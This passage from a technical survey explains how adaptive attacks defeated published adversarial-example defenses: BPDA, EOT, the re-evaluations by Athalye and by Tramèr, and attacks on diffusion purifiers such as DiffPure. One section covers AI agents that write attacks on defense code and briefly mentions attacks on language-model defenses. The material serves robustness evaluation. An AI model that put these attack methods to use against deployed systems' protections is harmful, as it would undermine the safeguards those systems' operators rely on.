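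The best remedy is to compute the exact gradient through the purifier. The main obstacle is memory, because a computer normally stores every intermediate result of the forward pass for the backward pass. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2-gigabyte diffusion model that needs up to 25 gigabytes of memory after five denoising steps, and purifiers often use a hundred or more.

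Checkpointing avoids most of this by storing only selected results, such as the image after each denoising step. When the backward pass reaches a step, the computer recalculates that step's other intermediate results and then discards them. This takes more time but much less memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) applies checkpointing to diffusion purifiers with 100 steps and to a purifier like Hill and colleagues' with 1,500. Because of the computation involved, it uses subsets of 510 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. Lin and colleagues also use checkpointing and average the loss over noise draws, so their attack still includes EOT. Räber and colleagues successfully attacked a diffusion purifier after choosing a weaker one with nine steps, few enough for them to compute the gradient through the whole purifier.

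### When the average gradient fools nothing

EOT can fail even when the attacker computes the expectation exactly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) studied systems that pick one of several classifiers at random for each input. With only a few classifiers, the attacker can average over all of them without sampling error.

Suppose a defense picks one of two linear classifiers with equal probability, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. The input lies 0.9 from each classifier's decision boundary, and the directions to the two boundaries are at right angles. Moving a distance of 1 toward one boundary crosses it, so the defense makes an error half the time. The average gradient points halfway between the two directions. Moving a distance of 1 that way covers only 0.71 toward each boundary and fools neither classifier.

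The average loss is misleading here. If each classifier's score equals the distance to its boundary, the average cross-entropy is 0.60 at the halfway point, which fools no classifier, and 0.54 at the point that fools one. Maximizing the average loss more effectively therefore leads to the point that fools no classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the system's expected accuracy. Using it, they found that the random ensembles they tested were less robust than a single adversarially trained network.

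Tramèr and colleagues encountered a related problem when attacking a detector that compares a classifier's logits with and without random noise. Adding EOT to PGD made the adversarial examples more stable under noise, but they still had abnormally high confidence, which the detector could detect. The attack worked only after they changed its objective to matching the logits of an ordinary image from another class and applied EOT to that objective.

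### Gradients that hold only at a single point

EOT averages the gradient over the defense's random choices at a fixed image x. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) notes that this improves the estimate of the gradient at x but gives no information about the gradient at a nearby point x + δ. If the loss is very jagged, even the exact gradient at x is useless for a step of ordinary size.

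Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network of this kind that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, which makes the loss jump. Because the network isn't random, ordinary EOT has nothing to average, so at each step they averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the current image. This reduced accuracy to almost zero in 100 steps and required two million gradients per image.

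## Published defenses that lost their robustness to adaptive attacks

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated nine defenses from one conference using BPDA, EOT and reparameterization. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen newer defenses. By then, most designers were already testing their own work with adaptive attacks. Both studies kept to the threat models the designers had chosen, so the accuracy the defenses lost had never reflected real robustness.

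### The nine defenses of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One was the paper on the LID detector described earlier. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly.

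| Defense | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each color value into zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| LID detector | Rejects images with unusual distances to their neighbors | CIFAR-10 | 2 |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
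| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | ImageNet | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest generated one | MNIST | 55 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on examples made for an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15 |

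The figures for thermometer encoding and PixelDefend are for the versions without adversarial training. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.031, except for LID and cascade adversarial training, where it was 0.015. The tests of the input transformations and Defense-GAN used ℓ2 budgets.

Some of the original tests were very weak. The test of stochastic activation pruning, for example, used a single gradient step computed from one random draw. Other tests were more thorough but still overestimated the defense's robustness by a wide margin.

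### Thermometer encoding: from 80% to 30%

Buckman and colleagues designed thermometer encoding to break up the nearly linear way in which neural networks respond to their inputs, which causes adversarial examples according to one theory. The encoding turns each input value into a row of zeros and ones. PGD can't take small steps on these rows, so they built an attack that can handle them, LS-PGA. Under this attack, a network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Accuracy rose to 80% when they also used seven steps of LS-PGA for adversarial training, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

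In another of their results, adversarial images computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the defense's accuracy to 67%. This transfer attack was more effective than the white-box attack, which is a sign of gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, approximating the encoding's jumps with ramps. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at half the usual budget and 0% at the full budget. On the adversarially trained version, they first reproduced the 80% under LS-PGA, then got 30% with their own attack, 17 points lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. They explain that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and so never learned to resist a stronger one.

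### Random resizing and padding: from 32.8% to 0%

This defense rescales a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position on a 331 × 331 canvas, filling the rest with zeros. There are about 12,500 combinations of size and position.

The designers tried three attacks. One did not account for the defense, one treated the defense as a single fixed combination, and the strongest optimized the image against a small fixed set of combinations. The strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. The designers dismissed an attack on a much larger set as computationally "impossible" and added that it might not converge.

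An attacker doesn't need to try every combination, though, because EOT samples a few new ones at each step. With a budget of 0.031, Athalye and colleagues made the network give a chosen wrong label to every image they tried. Accuracy was 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

The designers' strongest attack did take the defense into account, but it had overfitted to its small set of combinations.

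### PixelDefend: from 46% to 9%

PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a probability to every possible image. PixelDefend's designers argued that adversarial examples mostly lie where this probability is low, so the defense searches within a distance ε of the incoming image for the most probable version and passes that to the classifier. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier at a budget of 0.031.

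The PixelDefend paper ruled out an attack through the whole system because the gradient would vanish through the long search and the attack would require too much computation. Both problems are real, but Athalye and colleagues avoided them with identity BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%. They tested a close copy of the defense, using a newer version of the generative model because trained weights were available for it. They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found no gain over that classifier alone.

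### Why the adversarially trained network kept its claim

Nothing in Mądry and colleagues' network blocks or randomizes the gradient, so PGD can find strong adversarial examples during training, and an evaluator can use the same gradients to check the result. The original evaluation also included the checks for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The claim was limited to one norm and one perturbation budget.

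The accuracy claimed for cascade adversarial training also held up under re-evaluation, but it was only 16% at a budget of 0.015. Mądry and colleagues' network keeps over 70% at that budget. The cascade method's designers had used a strong attack and reported the low result, which left little to refute. A claim that survives re-evaluation shows that the original measurement was sound, but the defense may still be weak.

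### Thirteen defenses that came with adaptive evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each to illustrate a different idea, and circumvented all of them. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defenses replied when contacted and confirmed the results.

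The table gives some of these results for CIFAR-10, as accuracy in percent.

| Defense | ℓ∞ budget | Designers' evaluation | Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57 | under 5 |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50 | 32 |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 8/255 | about 57 | 43.9 |
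| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 8/255 | 55 | 37 |

The last three defenses kept substantial accuracy, but all three use some form of adversarial training, which probably accounts for most of that accuracy. Mixup inference, for instance, averages a network's outputs over blends of the incoming image with other images. The network scored 42.5% without the blending, so the blending added almost nothing.

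Unlike the 2018 study, the work by Tramèr and colleagues required no new techniques. They conclude that the problem was how designers used the existing attacks.

### k-Winners-Take-All

The k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) defense, described at the end of the previous section, keeps only the k largest values in each layer. Its designers deliberately made the loss discontinuous so that the gradient would be useless to an attacker. They reported 13.1% accuracy at 8/255 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

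The designers ran their gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also ran a transfer attack from a separately trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally, and even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such an attack can hardly refute a claim of 50% robustness. The designers hadn't tried any black-box attack that queries the defended network itself.

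Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the loss along a line through an image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1%. Each PGD step crosses many of these stretches, but the gradient it follows describes only the one where the step starts.

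Averaging the gradients at random points around the image smooths out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. A ResNet-18 of the same kind keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the added defense had made adversarial training ineffective, because the attack used in training also failed to produce strong adversarial examples.

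### "The Odds are Odd"

*The Odds are Odd* is the title of a 2019 paper that proposes the noise-based detector mentioned in the previous section. It relies on the idea that noise disturbs the classification of an adversarial example more than that of an ordinary image. For an image x whose predicted class is y, the detector computes, for every other class i,

[z_y(x) − z_i(x)] − average over noise η of [z_y(x + η) − z_i(x + η)],

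where z stands for the logits. This is the amount by which the predicted class's lead shrinks when noise is added. If it exceeds a threshold for any class i, the detector rejects the image. The designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at 8/255.

The following invented numbers show how different attacks fare. Suppose the threshold is 3.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage | Rejected? |
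|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 6 | 5 | 1 | no |
| CW example | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | yes |
| PGD example | 40 | 25 | 15 | yes |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | 34 | 6 | yes |
| Example with copied logits | 6 | 5 | 1 | no |

CW stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily restores the true class. PGD goes much further past the boundary, but it gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead, which noise greatly reduces. The designers also tried adding EOT to PGD, but the lead is still abnormal.

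An attacker therefore needs an image whose lead and stability both look ordinary. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimize

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²,

so that the altered image x′ would have about the same logits as x_t. This fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one type of noise and 10% when it used ten types. The version with ten is far more expensive to run, and its thresholds have to be looser to keep the number of false alarms the same. Tramèr and colleagues then applied EOT to the new objective, and the detector caught none. It rejected these images less often than it rejected ordinary ones.

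The classifier behind the detector was not adversarially trained. Earlier research found that it is hard to make one image produce another image's logits on an adversarially trained network, so Tramèr and colleagues expect this attack would probably fail on one. They leave open whether a different attack would work.

### Simple attacks on complicated defenses

In every case, Tramèr and colleagues' attack was simpler than the one the defense's designers had used. Each extra term in an attack's loss can interfere with the others, and it is hard to find out why a complicated attack failed.

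*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* presents another 2019 detector, which accepts an image only if its prediction is stable under noise and a gradient attack can change that prediction within a limited number of steps. Ordinary images usually have both properties. The designers' adaptive attack combined four loss terms, one to fool the classifier and three to pass the detector's checks. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term outweighed the other three.

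The adaptive attack first used plain PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial example. This example passed the detector's noise check but was too far from the decision boundary to pass its other check. The attack then searched along the straight line between the example and the original image for a point that passed both. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

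It also helps to find out which part of a defense determines the outcome. One of the thirteen, a generative classifier, runs three networks for each class and adds up four scores, which are computed partly from random draws. The result then goes through a detector. Tramèr and colleagues printed the four scores and found that only one differed much between classes. Running PGD against that score alone brought accuracy below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

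On CIFAR-10, the defense was even easier to attack because its classifier worked on features from an ordinary pre-trained network rather than directly on the image. Tramèr and colleagues changed each image until its features matched those of an image from another class. Everything downstream then received what looked like an ordinary image, so the attack fooled the classifier and the detector together every time.

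The defense based on error-correcting codes combines many networks, each trained on a different two-way split of the classes. Its code applied a sigmoid function to each network's output and then took logarithms twice, which made the gradients numerically unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps for the attack and used the CW margin loss, accuracy fell from 57% to under 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five restarts, reduced accuracy to under 5%.

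### A loss that measures the attacker's goal

An attack can also fail because its loss doesn't measure success, even if the optimizer maximizes that loss perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. With a consistent loss, a higher value always means a stronger attack.

The generative version of asymmetrical adversarial training has one detector per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The designers' attack maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. If the true class scores 5 and two wrong classes score 1 and 0, adding 3 to every score raises the attack's loss from 1 to 4, but the true class still leads by 8 to 4. The attack can therefore use its whole perturbation budget without changing the predicted label.

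For each wrong class, Tramèr and colleagues instead maximized that class's score minus the highest other score. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The accuracy of a second version, in which the detectors only check the output of a separate classifier, fell from 30% to 11%. Tramèr's team had initially expected the defense to hold because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

An attack can succeed without a consistent loss. EMPIR lets three networks of different numerical precision vote on the label. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it with a loss based on the average of the three networks' probabilities, which they knew was inconsistent because two networks can outvote the third however confident it is. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, so they saw no reason to build a better loss.

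Breaking the ensemble diversity defense didn't require a new loss. The defense trains several networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. Its original evaluation used a long list of attacks, but the three main ones were close relatives of PGD and took only ten steps of ε/10. Together, those steps can move a color value by at most ε, which is half the width of its permitted range.

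Tramèr and colleagues tripled the attack's step size, which lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy was 20% with 50 iterations, 10% with 250, and 7% when they also ran the attack three times per image. On the images that the network still classified correctly, they used a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the network already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary toward the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times lowered accuracy to 0%.

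### When an adaptive attack stops being adaptive

ME-Net deletes a random selection of pixels, reconstructs the image from the rest and classifies the result. BPDA had defeated similar defenses in 2018, so the ME-Net paper tested its defense using PGD with identity BPDA. This attack addressed ME-Net's non-differentiability but not its randomness, because it didn't average the gradient over the random deletions. The paper relied on restarts instead, which don't help much if every step within a run follows a noisy gradient.

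Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the original result of 35% accuracy for the ordinarily trained version and 50% for the adversarially trained one. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each attack step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%, respectively. The 32% is again lower than the accuracy of adversarial training alone.

Mixup inference had a similar problem. Its designers dealt with randomness by running PGD several times and averaging the resulting adversarial examples, but when the individual attacks fail, their average usually fails too. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients within each step, which produced the 43.9% in the table.

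Whether an attack is adaptive depends on the defense it is used against. BPDA with the identity was adaptive against PixelDefend, because Athalye and colleagues chose it after studying what PixelDefend does to gradients, but it was an off-the-shelf attack against ME-Net. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. *The Odds are Odd* is close to an example, since its detector caught most adversarial examples from CW, PGD and PGD with EOT, but none from an attack aimed at the detector. Tramèr and colleagues therefore ask designers not to use the thirteen attacks in their paper as templates, and to treat tests with earlier attacks as a sanity check.

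The word "adaptive" also has a second meaning that can hide this problem. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that machine-learning papers use it for attackers who know the defense, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine their attempts by interacting with the target. It proposes calling the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". In those terms, standard Square is iterative-adaptive because it uses the result of each query to choose the next, but it isn't defense-adaptive because it runs the same way against every target.

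In practice, adapting an attack to a defense takes several rounds of work. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, listed reasons the defense might fail, and tested them one at a time. When an attack failed, they looked for the cause, for instance by plotting the loss or comparing the parts of a score, and changed the attack accordingly. Readers can judge an evaluation much better when it reports these steps, including the failed attempts, than when it only calls the attack "adaptive".

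Defenses of language models have since shown the same pattern. Many failed against the stronger adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), although *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that some remain robust.

### Automated search for adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues argue that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In 2020, they cited the results of AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had run on four of the same thirteen defenses. On two of the four, AutoAttack succeeded only partially, while the hand-made attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also couldn't be applied directly to detectors.

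A year later Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the job. They observed that experts mostly recombine known parts, so they built a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, that searches through the combinations:

1. Try removing each layer of the defended network, or replacing its backward pass with one of three BPDA stand-ins, and keep the change that makes a standard attack most effective.
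2. Try 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images, and repeat until one combination remains.
3. Run that attack on all the images, then search again for an attack on the images that survived. Stop after three attacks.

The tool attacks the modified network but checks every result on the real one, for the reasons given in the section on BPDA.

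Yao and colleagues tested their attack-search tool on 24 defended models. On ten, it lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack, which they had extended with BPDA to make the comparison fair. On five leading adversarially trained models, its results differed from AutoAttack's by less than 0.1 points. These models have usable gradients, so a standard attack was already about as strong as any the tool could find.

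For three defenses there were also hand-made attacks to compare with. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Automated search | Hand-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 5.40 | 2.31 | 0.16 |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 6.25 | 3.07 | 0 |
| A detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64 | 26.87 | 31.6 |

The search found attacks nearly as strong as the experts' on the first two defenses and stronger than the designers' own best attack on the third. The third defense required a sequence of eight attacks, because the usual three left robust accuracy at 39.54%. Before testing k-WTA, Yao and colleagues removed the NES attack from the tool's library because it was already known to work against that defense.

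The search also showed that the best stand-in function for BPDA depends on the defense, so one copied from an earlier paper may not suit another defense. On thermometer encoding, BPDA left 18.5% accuracy with the identity function and 3.7% with a small trained network. On defenses that use JPEG compression, the identity function worked best.

A short time limit can undo the benefit of an adaptive attack. Yao and colleagues normally gave each attack at most three seconds per image. Under that limit, the adversarially trained k-WTA network kept 63.56% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, only slightly below the 64.91% it kept under AutoAttack. With 30 seconds per image, its accuracy fell to 17.70%. The longer attack took 38 hours on one graphics card, while the shorter one took under two.

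Yao and colleagues don't claim that their tool replaces the expert. It can only combine what is in its library, and they expect people to keep inventing new kinds of attack. The informal theorem also applies to the tool, since a designer could tune a defense until the search finds no successful attack.

### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent can read a defense's code and write its own attack instead of choosing one from a library. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well language models do this. It contains 51 implementations of published defenses, taken from the original research code or from other people's versions, and 24 tidy re-implementations from an online course, called "homework exercises" in the paper. The agent gets the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must return adversarial versions of the images. A defense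 counts as broken if its accuracy on these versions falls below half of its clean accuracy.

The agent works in four stages. It gets the defense to run on an image, makes it differentiable, tries a single FGSM step to see whether the gradient is useful, and then extends this to a multi-step attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on real-world code among the models in the benchmark's first version. It completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

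Most of the failures came before any attack had begun, and many had little to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. Other failures came from the problems that BPDA addresses. In one case, the model wrapped a non-differentiable defense in a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the model never found the right fix. Giving the model the published attack on a defense, where one existed, didn't significantly raise its success rate.

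Agents did much better in the final version of the benchmark (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), where the best combination of agents broke 87% of the homework defenses and 37% of the real-world ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke nearly as many of the homework defenses (75%) but only 13% of the real-world ones, so success on clean examples was a poor predictor of success on messy research code. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

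These results weaken at least the strongest form of the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Tramèr and colleagues' argument is convincing for a fixed tool, because a designer can tune a defense against it. It applies much less to an agent that studies each new defense, forms a hypothesis about its weakness and revises the attack when it fails, because they recommend the same procedure to human experts.

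Designers can already use such an agent cheaply, since an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in the benchmark's first version. Anyone can check the adversarial images it produces within the budget by running the defense on them. If it produces none, the designer should look at where it stopped, because an agent that never got the code to run hasn't tested the defense.

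## Purification defenses under successively stronger attacks

Researchers have tested DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, against a series of stronger attacks since 2022. Most kept the dataset, budget and classifier architecture the same, so the scores can be compared. DiffPure's designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Later attacks reduced this to between 40% and 47%.

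### How diffusion purification works

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had already used generative models to clean images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed using a diffusion model instead. Their purifier, DiffPure, works as follows:

1. Add noise. The system replaces the incoming image x by √α · x + √(1 − α) · n, where n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each color value. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the image remains.
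2. Denoise. A neural network estimates the noise in the current image. The system subtracts a small share of the estimate, adds a little fresh noise and repeats this until it reaches a clean image.
3. Classify. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues run the noising process to a tenth of its full length, which gives an α of about 0.90 with the usual noise schedule. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 on the 0–255 scale, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8. Denoising takes 100 steps, the first of which removes about 2% of the estimated noise.

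The amount of noise is a compromise. Too little leaves the attacker's changes in place, and too much erases the object along with them.

### The promise of robustness to unseen attacks

DiffPure's diffusion model never trains on adversarial examples, so it can't overfit to one attack. DiffPure beat adversarial training in a comparison across three kinds of perturbation.

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems, but neither guarantees robustness. The first shows that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more alike as noise is added, but not how alike they are at the noise level DiffPure uses. The second gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. That bound is always at least the size of the original perturbation, so it can't show that purification removes any of it.

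A short calculation suggests why noise alone isn't enough. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 color values by 8 levels has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The noise is larger in each value, but its direction is random, so its standard deviation along the attacker's pattern is only about 0.17, too small to hide the pattern. Purification can still remove the pattern if the denoising network treats it as noise, but an attacker can search for patterns that the network treats as part of the picture.

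The designer must also choose the noise level, and the best choice depends on the attack. Nie and colleagues found the highest accuracy at 7.5% of the full noising process for ℓ∞ attacks, 10% for ℓ2 attacks and 15% for image warping. Choosing a level from such results mildly tunes the defense to the attack. They used a single level in their test on all three kinds of perturbation.

### Why the gradient is expensive

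A white-box attacker needs the gradient through all 100 denoising steps. The memory for ordinary backpropagation grows with the number of denoising steps, and Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit no more than 20 into 40 gigabytes. Because purification is random, the attacker also has to repeat it at each attack step. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step purifies each image 4,000 times, which takes 400,000 evaluations of the denoising network and a backward pass through each. Even with the purifier shortened to 30 network evaluations, one such experiment on 512 images would have taken Lee and Kim almost ten days on one A100 graphics card.

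Nie and colleagues knew that a serious test had to include the purifier, and they criticized earlier work for avoiding the full gradient. They used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward in time. It uses the same amount of memory however many steps the purifier takes. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

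Lee and Kim tried a simpler approach. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they computed exact gradients through a 20-step version of DiffPure by ordinary backpropagation. They used these gradients to approximate those of the real 100-step version, then tested the resulting adversarial images on that version.

### DiffPure's score from 2022 to 2026

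All results in the table use CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier without adversarial training. "Draws" means the number of random purifications per attack step, and a dash means the score was reported without a step count.

| Attack and source | Gradient through the purifier | Steps | Draws | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, Nie and colleagues (2022) | Adjoint method | 100 | 20 | 70.64 |
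| BPDA, Lee and Kim (2023) | Identity | 100 | 20 | 81.45 |
| PGD, Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | 200 | 20 | 74.38 |
| AutoAttack, Lee and Kim | 20-step version | 100 | 20 | 63.60 |
| PGD, Lee and Kim | 20-step version | 200 | 20 | 46.84 |
| APGD, *MEFA* (2026) | Exact | — | 20 | 45.69 |
| DiffHammer, run by Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure* | 5-step version | 50 | 5 | 40.64 |

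Lee and Kim's two PGD results differ by 27.5 points solely because they computed the gradient differently. With the better gradient, PGD also beat AutoAttack by almost 17 points. AutoAttack tends to stop at images that the defense misclassifies only on a favorable random draw, as Sitawarin and colleagues found for another random defense. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that AutoAttack's version for random defenses is sometimes weaker than its standard version against these purifiers, and therefore uses PGD with exact gradients.

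Identity BPDA was the weakest attack, because a purifier that partly regenerates the image responds to input changes very differently from the identity function. It had still been the usual adaptive attack on purifiers, and Nie and colleagues used it to compare DiffPure with earlier purifiers.

Evaluators also have to find by trial how much they can shorten the purifier. Lee and Kim's attack left 50.12% accuracy with 10 denoising steps instead of 20, and 62.93% with four. An evaluator who tried only four steps would have concluded that DiffPure was fairly robust.

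Exact gradients have changed the average score little since then. *ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing to compute them for a 100-step DiffPure and reported 45.83% under 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws. Each of these tests used about 510 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain the differences between 46.84%, 45.83% and 45.69%. The DiffHammer result is lower, but Collaert and colleagues tested a DiffPure with ten denoising steps, so part of the gap may come from the defense. The score seems to be leveling off in the low forties, which is encouraging for DiffPure, although an attack with a better objective could still lower it.

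### How to count errors when the purifier is random

*DiffAttack* (2023) attacks the purifier's intermediate images as well as its final output. It attributes the failure of earlier automatic attacks on diffusion purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. It reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure under its attack. *MEFA* reran the attack and tested the saved images with fresh noise, which gave 55.49% accuracy, or 61.57% when the system averaged over 50 purifications of each image.

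The reason may be how the attack saves its results. If it stops at the first image that fools one random purification, some of the saved images succeed only by chance, and the defense classifies them correctly when purification is run again. *MEFA* therefore checks the images separately from the attack. Averaging over 50 purifications raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered accuracy under *MEFA*'s attack from 45.69% to 42.75%. Its adversarial images therefore fooled the defense on average, and averaging out the randomness didn't help the defender.

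DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, is designed for an attacker who may submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one error. It also replaces EOT's plain average with a method that finds the vulnerable random draws and concentrates on them. This addresses the problem Dbouk and Shanbhag described, where the average gradient points in a direction that does not cause an error.

Collaert and colleagues report DiffPure's accuracy under DiffHammer both as an average, 40.64%, and as the share of images it classified correctly in all ten submissions, 17.70%. Without any attack, the figures were 89.99% and 73.69%. DiffPure's randomness therefore causes occasional errors on about a quarter of ordinary images, and an attacker who can resubmit benefits from these errors without having to cause them.

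DiffBreak (2025) can't go into the table. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes it as an attack that limits LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, and sets no ℓ∞ budget. Low accuracy under DiffBreak therefore would not refute a claim about robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. DiffBreak also takes a majority vote over several purified copies, which is a reasonable way to run a random purifier but makes it a different system from one that uses a single draw.

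### What better gradients revealed about the design

Lee and Kim used their attack to re-examine several improvements to diffusion purification. One purifier, GDMP, guides the denoising to keep the result similar to the incoming image, which preserves detail and raises clean accuracy. Without guidance, GDMP scored 87.70% on clean images and 38.44% under PGD with EOT. With guidance based on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, it scored 93.75% and 6.88%. Because the incoming image contains the attack, guidance toward it preserves the attack too. Identity BPDA showed almost none of this drop in robustness, with scores of 75.23% without guidance and 74.02% with it.

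Nie and colleagues had also reported that DiffPure and adversarial training work better together than alone. Under Lee and Kim's attack, the combination did worse than adversarial training alone. One adversarially trained network scored 69.03% by itself, 58.24% with a light purifier in front and 52.97% with a stronger one, probably because it had trained on images with small perturbations and not on images that a diffusion model had redrawn.

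Randomness helped DiffPure less than it first appeared to. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a version whose denoising is deterministic. Under AutoAttack, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% and the deterministic version 39.86%, a gap of 31 points. Lee and Kim's best attacks reduced these to 46.84% and 35.96%, a gap of 11 points. Much of the original advantage apparently arose because a random system is hard to attack with a poor gradient.

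DiffPure still compares well with adversarial training in some settings. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a ResNet-50 classifier, it kept 38.71% accuracy under PGD with EOT, compared with 39.11% for the best of three adversarially trained networks, and its clean accuracy was higher, at 71.48% compared with 63.86%. The ImageNet attack on the purifiers used only 20 steps, while the CIFAR-10 attack used 200. Adversarial training was about 19 points ahead on CIFAR-10, and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the best adversarially trained network scored 60.90% and DiffPure 34.30%.

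Lee and Kim's own purifier repeats the noising and denoising eight times, with less noise in the early rounds. It kept 55.82% accuracy under their strongest attack, 9 points more than DiffPure. The same purifier scored 70.47% under AutoAttack, 88.40% under identity BPDA and 89.38% under Square, which Lee and Kim had not used to tune it. Testing with only these three weaker attacks would have overstated its robustness.

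### FlowPure: a purifier trained on one attack

DiffPure avoids training on attacks. Collaert and colleagues tried the opposite, and their results show what a designer gains and loses by it. FlowPure is a neural network v that learns to move an adversarial image x₀ to its clean original x₁ in a straight line. For a random time t between 0 and 1, training minimizes

‖ v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖², where xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁.

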